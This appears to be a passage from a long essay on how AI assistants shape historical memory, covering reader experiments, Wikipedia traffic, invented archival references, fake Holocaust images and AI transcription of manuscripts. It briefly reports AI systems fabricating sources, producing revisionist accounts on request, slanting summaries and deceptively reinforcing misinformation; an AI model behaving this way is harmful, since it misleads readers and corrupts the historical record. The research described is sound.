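The third of the five claims is that readers absorb AI accounts, retain them and pass them on. Testing it requires studying readers, because saved answers about a subject such as Tiananmen Square show only what a model wrote. Experiments have tested whether people recall the facts in an AI text, whether it shifts their opinions, and whether AI material gives them false memories. A slanted summary may teach readers plenty of correct facts and still skew their opinions.

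### Remembering the Seattle strike

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked 193 Americans to read about the Seattle general strike of February 1919 and then answer factual questions. Some read a text by experts at the University of Washington, and others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 65,000 workers joined the strike, which was the first general strike in the United States. Most Americans know little about it, so participants probably learned the answers they knew from the text they read.

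Readers of the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of the experts' text. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from the first group would outscore one from the second about 63 percent of the time.

The second experiment had about 1,900 participants, who resembled the US population in age, income and other respects. It added the protests of the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups whose 1968 campaign led American universities to create ethnic studies departments. This time the human-written texts were Wikipedia articles, lightly edited to match the AI summaries in length. The advantage of the AI summaries was again 0.48 standard deviations.

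Men and women benefited, as did people at every level of income, education and digital skill. Black participants may have been an exception, but there were only 115 of them, too few for a clear result. Telling readers that AI had written the text made no significant difference to their scores.

The AI summaries had shorter sentences and scored better on standard readability measures. This could explain their whole advantage, but Karell and colleagues tested too few texts to find out. If it does, a plainly written children's encyclopedia might do as well.

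The first experiment also gave the AI summary an advantage, because ChatGPT received the questions and answers before writing it. The second tested readers only on facts that appeared in every version of the text. But ChatGPT drafted the questions from those four versions, three of which it had written, so the wording of the questions may have suited its own summaries.

Both experiments measured recall of correct facts within minutes of reading. In ordinary use, an assistant sometimes gets facts wrong, and people would probably remember errors in a clear text just as well as correct facts, as students did with films. The questions also couldn't show what a summary had left out.

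### Learning to plant a vegetable garden

The marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found a less favorable result in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In most of the experiments, people used either ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search to research a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice to a friend. Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the ChatGPT users felt they had learned less and wrote advice that was shorter, less factual and more generic.

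One possible reason is that Google had shown people a wider range of facts. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports that researchers tested this by giving 1,979 people the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary. The people who read the websites still wrote richer advice. In an experiment with about 800 people, adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't help either. Only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

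These results are compatible with those of Karell and colleagues because the tasks were different. Karell and colleagues gave every participant a finished text, and the more readable text did better. Melumad and Yun compared reading a finished text with reading several pages and combining them. A Wikipedia article is also a finished text, so someone who reads nothing else might learn as shallowly as a ChatGPT user.

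The studies also measured different things. Someone may remember when the Seattle strike began but be unable to explain to a friend why it failed. Melumad recommends AI for quick factual answers but advises against relying on it alone for deeper knowledge. However, the participants gave advice on gardening and healthy living rather than history, and they were paid the same regardless of its quality. People who care about a subject may put more effort into using an assistant.

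The advice people wrote after a web search varied more from person to person than the advice people wrote after reading AI summaries. If history works the same way, people who rely on summaries will be less able to fill the gaps in one another's knowledge. In another experiment, reported by infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. So people who learn about the past from an assistant may be less convincing when they talk about it, which would slow the spread of both the facts and the errors they learned.

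### Three days later

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, describes a school experiment in England that tested memory of history after a delay. The analysis covered 344 pupils aged 14 and 15. Each pupil studied two passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. For one passage, they could ask a chatbot questions. For the other, about half the pupils took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. Nobody told them that a test would follow.

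Three days later, the pupils answered questions about the facts in each passage, scored out of 20. The first group averaged 8.8 on the passage they had studied with the chatbot and 10.8 on the one they had taken notes on. The second group averaged 9.0 with the chatbot alone and 9.7 with both the chatbot and notes. Yet 42 percent of the first group preferred the chatbot, while 27 percent preferred taking notes. Pupils also rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants noticed that they learned less from AI.

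No group simply read the passages, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed learning compared with reading alone. It used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2024. Without prompting, the pupils could write down only about four or five of the 50 main ideas in a passage, whichever method they had used. An advantage that researchers measure minutes after reading may therefore shrink a lot within a week.

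### Opinions about strikes and schools

A text can also influence opinions through what it emphasizes. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 1,912 Americans who had read about the Seattle strike and the student protests. The events, texts and number of participants match those in the second experiment on recall, so the opinions and test scores probably come from the same people.

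Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia and one was GPT-4o's default summary. For the other two, the researchers first gave GPT-4o liberal or conservative answers to survey questions, to make it write from that point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate. Afterward, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school and university courses should promote social justice. Their answers were placed on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

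| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations | Groups with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 | None |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | Conservatives only |

A difference of 0.1 is small. It is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full step along the scale, for example from moderate to somewhat liberal, while the other nine don't move.

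The two deliberately slanted versions both taught people more facts than Wikipedia did, even though they moved opinion in opposite directions.

The evidence is weakest for the default summary, which is closest to what ordinary users see. Its effect was statistically significant for all readers together but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further test moderately supported the conclusion that these groups had not shifted at all. An experiment with about 480 readers per version would detect a true effect of this size only about 58 percent of the time, so the result needs repeating.

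The study also had no group that read nothing, so GPT-4o's summary may have moved readers to the left, or Wikipedia's articles may have moved them to the right. The first explanation is more likely because Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans.

The conservative summaries influenced mainly people who already agreed with them, as Joseph Klapper would have expected in 1960, but the liberal ones also influenced conservatives. This difference may come from the model rather than the readers. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's leanings may have conflicted with instructions to write as a conservative but fitted those to write as a liberal.

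All these opinions were about present-day issues, and participants gave them right after reading. Nobody knows whether the participants also came to think better or worse of the 1919 strikers, or whether they still held the same opinions a month later.

### False memories

False details can also alter people's memories of something they have already seen or read. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 24 pictures to 200 Americans, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Afterward, one group saw the same pictures again, while the others saw versions that AI had edited, turned into five-second videos, or both. The edits changed 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice.

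The researchers then asked what had been in the original pictures. People who had seen the originals twice gave a false answer 19 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those who saw edited pictures and 39 percent for those who saw videos made from the edited pictures. The video group was also more confident in its false memories. Every picture in the second set was labeled as enhanced, so a general label doesn't prevent the effect.

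Written reports can also distort what people remember. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, asked 432 people to read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. Participants who read the false details remembered the incident less accurately and saw it differently, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

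Two safeguards largely worked. Some participants looked for errors in the report, and others watched footage from a police officer's body camera. Looking for errors had not helped students who watched historical films. Readers may find this easier because they can stop and compare a sentence with what they remember, while a film keeps moving.

Neither experiment was about history, and the one with pictures took place in a single session. False memories in this sense also require an original memory, which someone who first learns about an event from an assistant doesn't have. The experiments matter more for communicative memory. A person who marched in a protest in 2020 may later see an AI-enhanced picture of it with more police or a bigger crowd, and pass that version on to their grandchildren as something they witnessed. Going back to the original footage is a safeguard only if somebody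 has kept it.

### Talking people out of a falsehood

The strongest evidence that AI can change beliefs for more than a few hours comes from attempts to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's specific claims with evidence against them. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, according to Neuroscience News.

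Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in the chosen conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was just as large two months later, and it also occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the conversations had not covered, declined as well. Some of the theories concerned historical events, such as the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

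These figures come from the original article. The study's public data archive added correction data in September 2026, and its description now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses. A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, comes closest to testing how AI affects belief in a historical falsehood. The researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. One of the six, according to Fox Business' *AI chatbots shown effective against antisemitic conspiracies in new study*, was the claim that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is "unreliable or exaggerated". A third of the participants talked to a version of Anthropic's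 Claude instructed to debunk their theory. Another third talked to Claude about something else, and the rest were simply told that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

Talking to a version of the AI that debunked antisemitic conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by 16 percent, according to Ynet's *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*. The ADL, an American organization against antisemitism that supported the study, reports that the conversations worked for Holocaust denial as well as the other theories. About half of the initial drop remained more than a month later. This is a considerable effect for one short conversation about a centuries-old prejudice, although most of the belief remained.

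In both studies, the researchers told the model to argue against the falsehood, and the participants had agreed to take part. A Holocaust denier at home can instead ask an assistant for arguments supporting denial, and the models that Ortu and colleagues tested usually complied with requests for a revisionist account. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* mentions research in which an AI's deceptive reasoning strengthened people's belief in misinformation. A government that controls its country's main assistant could therefore use similarly patient, personal conversations to defend an official lie.

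### Whether small effects add up

A single summary that moves readers by a tenth of a point would hardly matter, but people who rely on an assistant read hundreds of its answers. Suppose that each answer moves a reader by an amount *a*, and that a share *f* of the shift so far is left when the next answer arrives. The total then approaches

a + af + af² + af³ + ... = a / (1 − f)

With *a* = 0.1, as for GPT-4o's default summary, the result depends almost entirely on how much people forget in between:

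| Share left when the next answer arrives | Long-run shift on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 |

The two debunking studies differ widely on how much of a shift in belief lasts. If half of it remains after a month, as Rabb and colleagues found, someone who reads one such answer a month will never move by more than about 0.2 in total. If none of it fades, as Costello and colleagues found, the shifts keep adding up. Both studies used long arguments about firmly held beliefs, and nobody has measured how quickly the effect of a short historical summary fades.

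The formula also assumes that the tenth answer shifts a reader's views as much as the first. It probably shifts them less, since a reader who already agrees can't shift as far. The formula further assumes that all the answers lean the same way, but an assistant might lean left on strikes and right on another topic, or a friend, a teacher or a second assistant might influence the reader in the opposite direction. Random slants mostly cancel out over many answers, but slants that an assistant repeats across a whole subject do not. GPT-4o seems to repeat its framing of labor and race in this way.

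Readers may accumulate facts differently from opinions. Forgetting the date of an event matters less to people who can ask for it again, as long as they remember that the event happened.

Repeated use may also change people's ability to judge claims for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over a month. Discussing the items with a chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone afterward, they did 15.3 percent worse in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more of the fakes.

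All the participants used the chatbot, so the decline may have other causes, such as boredom or harder items. Participants tended to do better on their own after the chatbot had asked them questions and guided their reasoning, and worse after it had simply given them the answer. An assistant might therefore teach a pupil more about judging sources by asking how a diary's author could have known something than by just calling the diary unreliable.

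Evidence from education is more encouraging. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that generally link the use of language models to better achievement and knowledge. But Kreijkes and colleagues caution that several studies in this field let students use AI during the test, so the scores measure what students can do with help instead of what they have learned. *The calculator analogy* also notes that no long-term studies exist yet.

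### What a study lasting years would have to measure

Researchers can randomly encourage some people to use AI more, since they can't forbid half the population to use it. Chen and Yang did something similar in Beijing when they gave students access to uncensored news and paid them to look at it. To study what people learn about history, researchers could give one group a good assistant and regular reasons to ask it about the past, and encourage another group to use books and encyclopedias.

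Such a study would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly 15.7/*d*² people. Detecting an effect of 0.14 would take about 800 people per group. But many people in both groups would use AI regardless of encouragement. If the encouragement raised the share of users by only 30 percentage points, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042, and each group would need about 8,900 people. Fewer people would be needed if the effect had grown over the years.

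Researchers would have to test participants after weeks, months and years, and measure more than how many facts they recall. Participants should also try to recognize facts they can't recall, since the presidents tests found a large gap between recall and recognition. They should also give their judgments about the past, such as who was responsible for a massacre or whether a strike was justified. To find out whether a public is coming to remember and forget the same things, researchers could compare the memories of every pair of participants, as the Princeton study did with its groups of ten.

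Finally, the researchers would have to save every answer that participants received, because companies replace their models within months. Without those records, they might find that people's beliefs had changed but be unable to tell whether the new beliefs came from the assistant.

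## How AI changes the historical record itself

The fourth claim in the argument is that AI changes the historical record itself. It adds false material, and it may weaken the places where people publish and keep true material. A reader may forget a chatbot's mistake within a week, but if she puts it in a thesis or on a web page, other people can still find it decades later. But AI systems also read old handwriting and find documents that historians have missed, so the record could become both richer and less reliable.

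### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

AI models learn a great deal from Wikipedia, which depends on its readers because some become editors or donors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that people had viewed about 8 percent fewer pages than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation found the decline only after investigating a surge of visits from Brazil and discovering bots disguised as people, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

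A comparison between two years can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that Google gave all American users AI summaries in May 2024 but did not do so in the European Union until 2025. They took about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German and counted the average monthly visits each received from search engines:

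| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The German figures approximate what would have happened to the English articles without the summaries. English visits fell to 84.3 percent of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2 percent. The ratio of the two is 0.945, so the summaries reduced the English edition's search visits by about 5.5 percent. A comparison with French articles gave 4.8 percent. The loss comes to about 100 million visits a month. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss occurred there, American search visits fell by roughly 13 percent. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes how the researchers measured referrals.

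The Wikimedia Foundation warns that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Evidence that editors are leaving is much weaker than evidence that readers are. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, recently created Wikipedia articles, then compared the articles it could imitate well with those it couldn't. In the year after ChatGPT's release, new articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to those it couldn't. They also lost about seven monthly edits, but that difference could be due to chance.

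The articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well had hardly changed in views or edits, though. The gap opened mainly because the other articles gained both. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so many of the articles it imitated badly were probably about later news, which may have attracted readers for reasons unrelated to AI.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, found no significant change in the number of Wikipedia editors in most languages. Three of the five exceptions were languages whose speakers mostly had no access to ChatGPT. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found a dip in activity when ChatGPT came out but no lasting change on the pages where editors discuss articles and set rules. That study used article edits as its baseline, so it can't show whether article edits fell.

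If editors did leave, articles on obscure subjects would probably suffer first, since a few committed people can already control articles that nobody else watches. According to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), the foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta for heavy use of its articles and slows down some automated copying. The fees can make up for lost donations, but they can't replace volunteers who stop editing.

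People also use AI to write some new Wikipedia articles. Researchers ran detection software on English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 and estimated that about 5 percent contained a lot of AI-written text. In 2025, Wikipedia's volunteers agreed that administrators could skip the usual week of discussion and delete articles that showed clear signs of careless AI use, such as references to works that don't exist.

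### Questions that nobody else can read

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, has lost far more activity than Wikipedia. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet very useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites. Users rated the remaining posts about as highly as before, so the site had not just lost its worst questions. Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT, but the comparison suggests that ChatGPT made the decline much faster.

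When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of a public forum, the answer may be just as good, but nobody else can learn from it. The same could happen to history forums such as Reddit's AskHistorians, where volunteers write long answers with sources, though nobody seems to have measured this. It also may not happen. A study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after Google's AI summaries appeared. Those summaries often link to Reddit, which may bring in people who would not have found it otherwise.

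### Documents that do not exist

In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives cover more than 150 years of wars, warned researchers that ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants were making up references to its files. It added that staff being unable to find a document didn't mean they were hiding it. A suspicious reader could easily conclude that they were hiding a file on a massacre when the file had never existed.

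A librarian at the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* that about 15 percent of the reference questions the library received by email seemed to come from ChatGPT, some of them with invented sources. That figure is one person's estimate, and no one has counted invented references across archives. *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again* (2026), from the history institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, describes fabrication by AI as less of a problem now than three years ago, but unlikely ever to disappear completely.

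An invented reference can last because scholars sometimes copy references without looking at the source. In a case unrelated to AI, the publisher Elsevier put a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", into a template that showed authors how to format references. By 2017 nearly 400 papers had cited it. An invented letter in an invented Red Cross file could spread in the same way, from a student's thesis to a book and then to a model's training data.

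Software can check references to published works against library catalogs and publishers' registers of article numbers. References to letters and diaries are much harder to check because many archives describe their holdings only by the box. An archivist may have to search several boxes before concluding that a letter isn't there.

### Photographs of people who never lived

People can now make a fake historical photograph by typing a sentence, whereas Soviet retouchers had to alter a real one. In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial warned that Facebook pages were publishing AI-made portraits of Holocaust victims, some of them invented. A BBC investigation found that some of the people behind such posts were earning money from the attention. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) suggests that motives range from self-expression to genocide denial, and that they are hard to determine because many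 accounts are anonymous.

Makhortykh says the volume of this material is growing but gives no count, and there is no reliable estimate of how many viewers believe it. He expects that people will have more trouble finding real sources and may stop trusting them. The loss of trust could be worse, because Holocaust deniers could use fake pictures of Auschwitz as a reason to dismiss genuine ones.

Experts can usually identify a fake by asking where it came from. A genuine photograph in a memorial's collection has a negative or an early print, and a record of who gave it to the memorial and when, all of which a picture on Facebook lacks. A fake is more likely to be mistaken for a real photograph when people copy it without its caption, because an editor looking for an illustration, or a developer collecting images to train a model, may then find it next to real ones. Blevins demonstrates the problem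 in *Generative AI and History in 2025* with three pictures of Abraham Lincoln, only two of which are real photographs.

In an open letter in January 2026, German memorial sites asked social media companies to act against fake pictures of the Holocaust, label AI images clearly and stop paying people who post such fakes. The Neuengamme memorial near Hamburg is among the institutions that have issued warnings.

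Technology companies have also developed provenance marks. Under the main standard, called Content Credentials, a camera or image generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and anyone can check whether the file has changed since. The mark works only if it stays attached. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and only one told viewers that it was artificial. A missing mark also doesn't prove that a picture is fake, since cameras in the 1940s didn't attach them. Archived web pages, an older safeguard, may work better for historical pictures. If a copy of a page saved in 2015 contains a photograph, today's image generators can't have made it.

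### Web pages that nobody saves

Saved copies of web pages come mostly from the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit that has stored dated versions since 1996 and lets anyone read them. These copies matter because web pages often disappear, a problem known as link rot that began long before chatbots. In 2024 Pew found that 38 percent of the pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available ten years later, and that 54 percent of Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link among their references.

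AI has given publishers a reason to stop the archive from copying their articles. They fear that AI companies will take the articles from the archive instead of paying for them. The Nieman Journalism Lab, which studies the news industry, reported in January 2026 that 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the archive's crawlers. Most belonged to the company that owns *USA Today*, but the *New York Times* was also blocking the archive.

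Publishers have a legitimate grievance, since they pay for the reporting and may lose sales to free copies. But a historian in 2060 may be unable to find out what a newspaper's website reported in 2026, or whether the paper later changed the article. Nobody knows how many articles will be lost, because most publishers keep their own copies for now. Those copies survive only as long as the publisher does, and outsiders can't use them to check the publisher.

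Dated captures have already helped repair Wikipedia, where by 2018 a program run with the Internet Archive had replaced more than 9 million dead links with links to saved copies. British law offers a way to meet the publishers' objection. Since 2013, the British Library and five other libraries have had the right to copy UK websites, but readers can generally see the copies only on computers inside the libraries. This restriction keeps out AI companies, but it also keeps out almost everyone else. The copies are still vulnerable, and a cyberattack in October 2023 cut off access to the British Library's web archive for more than a year. Jefferson wanted many copies of Virginia's old laws printed to protect them from loss, and the same argument applies to web archives.

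### Old handwriting

Most historical documents are handwritten, and most readers can't search them because nobody has typed them out. In 2024, the Canadian historian Mark Humphries and colleagues found that language models misread about 6 percent of the characters in English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. When a second pass corrected the first, the lowest error rate was under 2 percent. In October 2025, Humphries said a Google model then in testing was nearly perfect at transcribing handwriting.

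The newest models can also check their own transcriptions. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) gave OpenAI's model an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook and 353 images of its pages. Over a few hours, the model multiplied quantities by prices, compared the results with the handwritten totals, and used the differences to find and correct misread numbers.

*The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading nineteenth-century registers from Havana's royal prison with an AI model. The model read the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. Its typical mistake was to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offense or the line recording a prisoner's death. Like the omissions in a sanitized account, these are harder to notice than inventions, and a prison register has no totals to check them against.

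Standard accuracy scores barely change when a model makes such a mistake. If a page has 3,000 characters and the model skips a 30-character line about a death, the error rate rises by only one percentage point. But a historian who later searches the transcriptions for prisoners' deaths will undercount them, and a model trained on the transcriptions will learn the same undercount. Publishing the image of each page next to the text lets readers check the transcription against the original. Somebody also has to compare a sample of pages line by line, because a search can't find what the transcription omits.

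### Who drew the 1808 sketchbook

In 2020 Yale University's Beinecke Library bought an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 round trip from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior. It has 84 pages and 34 drawings, only three of which are dated, and shows places around the Great Lakes that were destroyed a few years later. Humphries came across it in 2022 and spent many hours trying to identify the artist.

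In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and he asked it the same question with very little guidance. After 22 minutes it named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French viscount who had served in the British army. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model found the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, who recorded on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior. The sketchbook's drawing of the Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, is dated 8 June.

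This made Chabot a good candidate, but thousands of people traveled that route in those years. The model also found a diary of Chabot's journey mentioned in a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis. The diary was only on microfilm, so the model couldn't read it. It predicted that the diary would settle the question and told Humphries where to look.

Humphries ordered copies of the diary. The handwriting matched the sketchbook's captions, and the dates and places agreed. On 18 June Chabot recorded his arrival at Fort St. Joseph on Lake Huron and wrote "I made a sketch", describing the same view of the fort as in the sketchbook. The diary runs to about 162 pages and is an important source on the fur trade. When Humphries gave the task to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, it took about 35 minutes and also named Chabot, but it did not find the diary.

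The footnote looked like the invented references that the Red Cross warns about, since both cite documents that can't be found online. Only an archive could show that this one was real. The case also partly answers the worry that undigitized documents will be forgotten. A model that had never had access to the diary brought it out of what Aleida Assmann calls the archive, because one scholar had mentioned it in a footnote.

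### The critics' objection

Some readers objected that identifying an artist is not representative of what historians do. Humphries took this objection seriously in a second post, *The Implications of Fast History* (2026). The post reports that Abe Zettek, the curator of Fort William Historical Park, had written to him after the first one. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing an exhibition, and Zettek had later found the diary too. They had not put their findings online.

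Humphries makes a good but limited argument that the task must be real historical work if a professional had chosen to do it. He also corrects his first post, which called it unlikely that a human could replicate what the model did. Two people had already done so, though far more slowly. Their result is strong evidence that the model was right, because they and the model worked independently. As with Marconi and Popov, this also raises a question of credit. Press reports named the model as the discoverer, and later models may learn that version unless Humphries's correction spreads as widely.

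The objection still applies to other kinds of history. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) thinks current models can solve problems that experts have already defined, whose sources are online, and whose solutions someone can clearly prove or disprove. The sketchbook fits this description almost perfectly, but the question of why Canada's fur trade declined does not, because historians can agree on every document and still disagree about the answer.

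Other critics reject the comparison altogether. A committee report from the Simpson Center (2026), a humanities institute at the University of Washington, calls it a "category error" to think that a language model could do historical work, because models fit data into existing frameworks while historians create new ones. NiCHE's *Flattened History*, a 2024 reply to an article Humphries co-wrote, argues that historians think by writing and can't hand the writing over to a model. Heppler (2025), in *Generative AI and the Work of History*, grants that a model can write a passable survey of the scholarship on a subject in fifteen minutes, but calls the result useless because writing such a survey himself led him to his second book.

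The sketchbook case refutes the committee's claim as stated, because forming a hypothesis and predicting where to find the proof is historical work by any ordinary definition. But it doesn't refute Heppler's point that historians may have fewer questions to ask the models if they stop doing the slow reading.

Speed also makes checking harder. Breen describes how GPT-6 Astra deciphered a German army message of 10 July 1941, encrypted with the Enigma machine, that earlier attempts had failed to break. The model seems to have used a note about newly found radio messages in Germany's federal archives. Frode Weierud, who studies historical codes, confirmed that the file numbers it gave were correct but couldn't tell where it had read the files. Readable text is evidence that a message was deciphered correctly, because a wrong key produces gibberish. There is no similar test for an argument about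 the causes of a war, so a historian who uses a model for one needs a record of every source it consulted.

### Asking the archive

Several archives now offer their own AI assistants. Finn and Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* examines examples from the European Parliament, the National Library of Luxembourg and the US National Archives. Each assistant answers questions by retrieving material from the institution's digitized holdings, and gives references.

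Finn and Khosrowi welcome these assistants as finding aids, the traditional name for lists and catalogs of what an archive holds. A search in ordinary language can bring together documents on the same theme that share no keywords. They object that the assistants also answer historical questions and that nothing clearly separates the two uses. The European Parliament's page had instructions to type a search and then to enter a question, and included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" as a suggestion. A demonstration at the US National Archives used the question of how President Kennedy's assassination had affected the Cold War.

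A finding aid leaves interpretation to the reader. A historian decides which documents to use, asks who wrote them and why, and looks for what the archive never collected. An assistant instead draws a conclusion for the user directly from a few retrieved documents. A user who gets a fluent answer about Kennedy may not realize that it is based on perhaps ten files out of thousands, or that Soviet archives would support a different account.

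Finn and Khosrowi's argument is conceptual, and they did not test how users understand the answers. They acknowledge that the assistants cite source documents and sometimes point out possible bias in them. They mainly recommend that archives describe the tools more carefully. An archive could go further by listing the documents first and providing a written answer only on request. It could then easily measure whether more people opened the documents.

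Historians can misuse the same shortcut. Vincent Hiribarren of King's College London spent three to four days reading a batch of documents on the war in Cameroon that began in 1945, and AI went through them in under five minutes, according to the college's *From archives to algorithms*. He could tell that some of the AI's answers were vague or speculative because he had read the documents himself.

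### Models that stop at a certain year

Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date, so the models can't have learned from recent fakes, AI-written pages or anything else published later. A group at the University of Zurich that includes Hans-Joachim Voth, one of the two economists who studied Nazi schooling, has trained the Ranke-4B family of such models, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In April 2026 Breen asked whether "vintage" models, including one called Talkie-1930, could start a new field in the humanities.

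A model whose training data ends in 1913 could show how people wrote about the invention of radio before the Soviet Union campaigned for Popov. Comparing its answers with those of a current model might reveal how much of today's account comes from later commemoration. Nobody has yet shown that this works as a safeguard. A wrongly dated scan or a modern introduction to an old book can add later knowledge to the training data. The models are also small by current standards and trained mostly on printed works that libraries have digitized, which contain little from people like the prisoners in Havana.

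Training a model only on text from before an early cutoff date keeps out modern fakes but not falsehoods published before that date. A model whose training data stops in 1946 could have learned from Soviet publications the false claim that the Germans committed the Katyn massacre, and its data would not include the Soviet admission of responsibility in 1990.

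## What happens over generations: models of feedback, narrowing and lock-in

The fifth claim is that later generations will inherit whatever AI answers have done to public knowledge. Nobody can test this directly, because ChatGPT is only four years old. Researchers have instead built formal models, which are sets of simple rules for how people and AI systems learn from each other, and worked out where the rules lead over many rounds. These models can't predict what a society will remember in 2100, but they show what would have to be true for knowledge to narrow or for a false belief to become permanent.

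### Cheap knowledge from the middle

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with widely known facts in the middle and little-known ones in the tails. For an English speaker, Marconi's part in the invention of radio would be near the middle and Popov's further out.

In each round of the simulation, 25 people decide whether to learn something, and how. They can draw a random sample from the whole curve, which stands for work such as reading a book or searching an archive. They can also get a sample from an AI, which takes less effort but covers only the middle of the curve. In the standard version, the AI's samples all fall within 0.75 standard deviations of the center, which leaves out more than 40 percent of the curve.

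Public knowledge is a second curve, estimated from the 100 most recent samples. Peterson measures how far this curve, p, is from the true one, q, with the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

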